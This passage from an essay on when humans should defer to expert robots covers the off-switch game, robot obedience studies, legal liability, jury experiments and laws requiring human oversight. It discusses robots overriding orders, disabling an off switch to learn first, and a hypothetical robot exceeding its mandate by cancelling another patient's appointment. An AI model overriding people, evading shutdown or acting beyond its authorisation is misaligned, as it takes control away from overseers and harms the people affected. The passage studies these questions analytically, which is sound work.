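That 40% limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it gives the drug. In general, if the robot's confidence that the drug will help is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, waiting is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. So when the two mistakes are equally bad, the robot should defer to the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong. This applies the argument for the better performer to a single decision, and it gives humans no special authority.

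Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

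### When the robot is too sure

The argument is weakest when the robot is confident and wrong. Suppose the drug still has only a 60% chance of helping, but the robot estimates 95%, and the physician is wrong in 10% of cases. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting, so the robot has stopped deferring in the kind of case where the physician was most needed.

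A designer can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty has to be accurate. That is difficult to guarantee, so a hospital has good reason to make the pump stop on command whatever the robot calculates. The hospital would lose some benefit when a physician stops the pump by mistake, but it would no longer depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability. The toddler example is compatible with this policy, because the car's designers can decide who is allowed to stop it, as Briggs and Scheutz do with social roles, instead of leaving the car to judge each attempt.

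The game makes other assumptions that may fail in practice. It covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that with another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The basic game also assumes that the human can tell whether the action is good, but a physician who hasn't seen the robot's latest readings may stop a treatment that is working.

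### When literal obedience does worse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer relationship, in which the robot learns from a series of orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate how much the human cares about each feature of the available actions. It then takes the best action by that estimate, even if the human has just ordered a different one.

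If a robot can refuse orders, chooses as well as possible and has the right model of the human, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot will always obey only if the human never makes a mistake. In their simulations, which had ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys was eventually largest with the least reliable humans, although it took longer to learn from them.

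The result can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a guide robot's model includes only distance and traffic, but its handler keeps ordering a longer route because the street is quieter. The robot may treat these orders as mistakes and take the short route. In the simulations, robots whose models left out features that the human cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

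Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, is consistent with its model. If the orders are often inconsistent with it, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

This work used only simulated humans. They made random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many orders, but real people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a handler always underestimated how long a route takes, the robot would mistake that error for a preference for long routes.

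"Disobedience" here also means doing something else instead, which is an override. A robot that suspects a mistake could ask first, which takes only a few seconds on most walks. Milli and colleagues advise that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. A guide dog's refusals are compatible with this advice because the dog knows something about the traffic that the handler doesn't, whereas Milli's robot is guessing what the human wants, which the human knows better. A robot with good sensors can therefore have a strong case for refusing to step in front of a car but a weak one for choosing a different street.

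### Skill and staying within a mandate

Even a robot that is excellent at its task may exceed its mandate, which is what people have authorised it to do. Suppose a hospital asks a robot to book an urgent scan, and it makes room by cancelling another patient's appointment without permission. A record of completed tasks would count this as a success. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in those tests, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits.

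The definition of an expert robot covers only skill, so a hospital would have to test separately whether the robot stays within its mandate. The hospital could set tasks in which the quickest method needs a permission the robot doesn't have, or tell the robot to stop when it has nearly finished, and count how often it goes ahead anyway. The hospital should also count how often the robot gives up on work it was allowed to do, because a robot could stay within its limits by doing nothing.

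The mandate matters more for overrides than for refusals. If a robot wrongly refuses to start a pump, someone can still start it by hand, but if it wrongly overrides a physician, it has already given the drug. If a robot never exceeded its mandate in 300 realistic tests, the hospital could be fairly confident that it would do so less than 1% of the time. At 1,000 orders a week, that could still mean several unauthorised actions every week.

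## Who answers for the team's decision

If the man with chest pain gets the clot-dissolving drug and dies because his aorta was torn, his family may want someone to blame, someone to pay, and someone to tell them why it happened. Moral responsibility means being a fair target for praise or blame. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face legal punishment. A duty to explain means owing the people affected an account of the decision. A hospital can be liable even if nobody behaved badly, and a physician who did everything right may still owe the family an explanation.

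Causing a death isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, which kills her colleagues. We wouldn't blame her as we would if she had dropped it on purpose.

### Four outcomes

After a disagreement, the physician's position depends on whose advice the team followed and how the patient fared.

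| | Good result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| The physician followed the robot | Few people ask for a justification | The physician can cite the robot's record, but may not know why it was wrong about this patient |
| The physician rejected the robot | The physician looks wise, but may have been lucky | The physician can give reasons, but the hospital's files contain advice that might have saved the patient |

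A physician who follows a robot's bad advice has to answer for a mistake the robot made. If the physician rejects the advice and the patient is harmed, the physician can explain the decision, but the robot's recommendation is on record. A family suing over an ordinary misdiagnosis has to find an expert to describe what a better doctor would have done, whereas here the robot has already described an alternative. That record can mislead a court, because the robot's advice might also have harmed the patient, or might have looked unreasonable at the time.

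### Is depending on a machine an excuse?

In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people who rely on an expert computer system may not be morally responsible for the accidents its errors cause. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. The user can't follow what the system is doing or rule out errors in it, and has to decide quickly without outside help.
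2. The user has good reason to think the system is right but can't check, so it would be irrational to refuse to rely on it.
3. The user therefore can't think the decision through independently or fully justify it to others.
4. A person who can't do these things isn't morally responsible for the result.

Van den Hoven calls this condition "epistemic enslavement" ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Rooksby's first objection is that the condition is very common. We depend on mechanics and on the engineers of the buildings we work in, often without being able to check their work before we act. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we suppose. A defender of van den Hoven's view could accept that it sometimes does, since we don't usually blame a driver whose brakes fail the day after a competent mechanic serviced them.

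Her second objection, which she considers more important, is that users keep more freedom than the argument allows. She distinguishes believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. An air traffic controller who has seen a plane heading for a runway may believe the runway is blocked but still accept the computer's report that it is clear, because the computer is usually more reliable. Accepting the report may be rational, but nothing compels the controller to do so.

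Even a user who believes false information may have a choice about how to respond. In a case van den Hoven discussed, French police officers shot dead the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Perhaps nobody should blame the officers for believing the listing, but the listing contained no instruction to shoot.

The police example works because the computer supplied a fact and left the response open, whereas an expert robot recommends the response itself. Rooksby concedes that a person may have no real choice if a machine gives an order and there is no reasonable alternative, and a physician with a few minutes to act is close to that position. But the physician can still justify the decision to the family by saying that the robot's record on such cases was better, which they can test, unlike a claim to have had no choice.

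Van den Hoven tried to restore some responsibility by giving users a duty to make sure they can do their work without causing harm. Rooksby answers that a junior employee can't find faults that the system's designers missed, and may not be able to tell whether false information came from the software or from a manager. She would give the duty to the organisation as a whole, which can assign it to particular people and give them time to carry it out. Staff would still report odd results. A physician can't investigate the robot during an emergency, but can report the next day that it seems to ignore unequal pulses.

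### Responsibility gaps

When a machine goes wrong, we usually hold its makers responsible, because they determined how it works. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn from experience, since their makers can't predict what they will do. We must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report that distinguishes several kinds of gap. Three match the family's demands: there may be nobody to explain the harm, to blame for it, or to pay for it.

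*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that loss of control creates a gap in responsibility. Suppose a driver knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He can't control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, people who choose to use a learning machine are responsible for the kinds of harm they could foresee, even if they couldn't predict the particular accident. The chapter allows for a possible gap when the harm was unforeseeable.

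A hospital that adopts the hypothetical 90% robot from earlier can foresee about 100 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. But while the epileptic driver could have avoided the risk by taking a bus, the hospital has no such safe alternative, because it can expect 300 mistakes if it relies on the 70% human instead. The hospital is responsible for its choice of robot, and that choice may have been a good one. In that case the family can get an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but there may be nobody who deserves blame.

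Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when a choice is tragic, meaning that any decision sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Someone who makes such choices can suffer guilt for years, and others may unfairly punish them for choosing wrongly when no choice was right. Delegating the choice to another person only moves this burden, but delegating to a machine could remove it, as long as nobody then insists on blaming a human.

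One objection is that the hospital's managers chose to use the machine, so they are as responsible as if they had made the choice themselves. Danaher replies that delegating even a tragic choice can be blameless. He would allow delegation only to a reliable machine and after open discussion, because managers could otherwise delegate to dodge responsibility. He also worries that people who delegate too much will stop developing their own moral judgement.

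Danaher's argument doesn't cover most disagreements between physicians and robots. The man's aorta either was torn or wasn't, and a team that gets this wrong through carelessness deserves blame. Even in a tragic case, where a gap in blame is welcome, the family of the patient who wasn't saved should still learn how the machine chose. For serious harm that nobody anticipated, Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which could pay the victims without finding anyone at fault.

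### Blaming the nearest person

When no one is clearly responsible for an accident, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a person who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation instead.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But other people had designed the control room that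 misled the operators, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, who had to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

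The idea of a crumple zone is therefore a reason to compare each party's share of the blame with its share of control, not proof that the human is innocent. A jury can make this comparison explicitly. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The car's Autopilot had been steering while the driver reached for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

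When a hospital gives physicians too many patients to have time to check the robot's recommendations, the physicians become a crumple zone: they take the blame for errors they had no time to catch, because their signatures make them look responsible for every recommendation. It would be fairer to blame whoever set the workload.

### The standard of care

A court decides whether a physician was negligent by asking whether they met the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. A wrong decision is therefore not necessarily negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains how English law applies this standard. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors aren't negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis.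 Courts have since been willing to question a doctor's failure to use an available diagnostic test when even a small chance of serious harm made that failure indefensible.

Following customary practice partly protects doctors from liability. A physician who rejects a robot's advice might be protected while most colleagues would do the same, but less so as the evidence for the robot grows.

Millar and Kerr find it harder to apply the standard when the hospital relied on the robot. If a human doctor had made the diagnosis, experts for each side would testify about how and why, and the judge would decide whether it was sound. If an opaque robot made it, perhaps nobody could give that testimony, and the hospital could offer only the robot's track record. Product liability doesn't fit well either, because the robot may have had no defect.

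One solution is for the court to judge the hospital's decision to rely on the robot instead of judging the robot's reasoning. It could ask whether anyone had tested the robot on similar patients, whether the record was up to date, and what the staff had learned about its weaknesses. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* proposes something similar. A doctor's duty to use or follow a machine would depend on whether an institution had endorsed it and whether enough information was available, both before its adoption and with each recommendation. If a hospital failed to keep or disclose relevant records, the court could draw conclusions against it, so that the hospital would not benefit from the robot's opacity.

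This gives judges something they can assess, but it doesn't help every victim. If the hospital tested the robot properly and used it sensibly, the dead man's family would probably lose a negligence case. They would then need a compensation scheme that doesn't depend on fault.

### If the law required the better machine

In 2019 Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that malpractice law could eventually make medicine worse by requiring the best available diagnosis. Their argument concerns machines that learn from medical records:

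1. Once a machine is demonstrably better at a kind of diagnosis, courts will treat its use as the standard of care.
2. A physician who overrides it will then take a serious legal risk, and hospitals will have less reason to pay for one.
3. Fewer doctors will train in that specialty, so fewer people will be able to check the machine or supply new human diagnoses for it to learn from.
4. The databases will fill with the results of the machine's own decisions, which may hide its mistakes.

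In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have the same symptoms, but 80 have one disease and 20 have another. The machine diagnoses all of them with the first disease, and they all get the treatment for it. If 80 recover, the records show that the treatment works 80% of the time. They don't show how the other 20 would have done on a different treatment, because nobody tried one. A machine that learns from these records has no evidence with which to correct the mistake.

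Froomkin and colleagues therefore want the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. They admit this will be expensive, since the hospital must pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also recognise that a doctor who overrules correct diagnoses may harm current patients for the sake of future ones.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* disputes the first step. Whether a doctor acts reasonably depends on what a person can understand and act on in the circumstances, so better statistics don't by themselves create a duty to follow the machine. This weakens the prediction for English courts, at least while machines remain hard to interpret. But fear of lawsuits can change doctors' behaviour before any court has ruled, and Froomkin and colleagues note that hospitals might replace doctors simply to save money.

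The later steps also don't show that a physician has to take part in every diagnosis. Having specialists diagnose a random sample of cases unaided would preserve some skill and some independent data, and would cost much less than having a doctor for every patient. It might not keep enough specialists in training if too few hospitals do it.

### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, juries often decide malpractice cases, so doctors have reason to care how ordinary people judge their use of AI advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm.

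When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not judged less harshly than those who accepted it. Participants therefore seemed to care both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI's advice. Physicians who followed nonstandard advice were in a better position than lawyers might have expected.

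Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed story, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share rose to 73% when an AI had found the bleed, and was 50% when the AI had missed it too. In the cancer story, the share rose from 65% to 79% when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms lowered the 73% to about 50%, but made no clear difference in the cancer story.

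These participants read short stories alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which might reduce or increase the effect. But the results suggest that radiologists have a legal reason to act on an AI's warning even when they think it is false. A patient who has an unnecessary second scan is much less likely to sue than one whose bleed a radiologist dismissed. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording the AI's false alarm rate, so that juries can see how often a sensible radiologist would have to reject its warnings.

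The invented pair from earlier shows when fear of lawsuits would push a physician to reject the robot. Suppose every mistake leads to a lawsuit. In 340 disagreements, always rejecting the robot produces 270 mistakes, and always following it produces 70. Rejecting it would be legally safer only if juries were nearly four times as likely to find against physicians who follow a robot as against those who reject one. Neither experiment suggests that juries are harsher on physicians who follow a robot. If the robot were only as accurate as the human, both policies would produce the same number of mistakes, and juries' attitudes could decide which one physicians adopt.

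### Laws that require a human

Some laws settle part of the question in advance by requiring a human role. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

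These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 is meant to give overseers real authority, because it requires that they be able to override the system and not just have the right to. But it doesn't generally require them to examine each case, and it sets no minimum time for doing so. It also doesn't require anyone to show that overrides improve decisions, although the evidence on human oversight gives reason to doubt it. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other features to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

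California has had a more specific rule for health insurers since January 2025. An AI system may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. A signature alone therefore doesn't satisfy the rule, but whether reviewers do more than sign depends on enforcement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account, but a reviewer working at that speed would have no real authority, even if the law required a human to decide.

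In September 2026 California also adopted a law on dismissals decided only by AI. A ban on such dismissals guarantees little if an employer can comply by having a manager approve whatever the software proposes. A bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2025 would have required more than a manager's approval. If an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to gather and examine other relevant information.

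In two data protection rulings in 2023, European courts gave more weight to who had effectively decided than to who had the formal right to decide. An Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's decisions to remove several drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in most of the decisions was little more than symbolic, and treated those decisions as automated. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

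### Accepting more mistakes for a human decision

If the machine is more accurate, these laws may increase the number of wrong decisions. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives a reason to accept that. Roles such as doctor, teacher and police officer come with moral rights and duties, and people in these roles must use discretion, for example in judging whether an aim justifies the means. Miller argues that existing robots can't recognise moral considerations or act for the sake of them. In his view, robots can do tasks inside an institution but can't properly hold a role in it, and humans should keep them under control.

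The argument is convincing for dismissals. Software can count how often a worker was late, but somebody has to judge whether a sick child excuses the lateness, and that judgement isn't a prediction that software could make more accurately. The worker can also challenge a manager's reasons and hold the manager to them. The argument is much weaker for the torn aorta, because discretion doesn't make anyone better at reading a heart tracing. The argument also allows a human to keep the role while adopting the machine's answer.

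A law can limit the loss of accuracy by reserving only some decisions for humans. Suppose an insurer's software is right about 95% of 10,000 claims and its human reviewers are right about 90%. If the reviewers decide every claim, they make about 500 more mistakes than the software would. If they decide only the 1,000 claims that the software would refuse, and the same two rates apply to those, they make about 50 more. Every patient whose claim is refused can then demand reasons from the person who refused it, which patients whose claims are approved have little need to do.

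In the emergency room, a human can answer for the robot without having the final say in each case. The hospital could name a senior doctor who approves the robot's authority to decide chest pain cases, reviews its mistakes and can withdraw that authority. If the man dies, this doctor would meet the family and explain what the robot recommended, how it had performed on similar patients, and why the hospital had decided beforehand to follow it. The physician on duty would answer for what they controlled, such as examining the man properly and telling the robot what they found.
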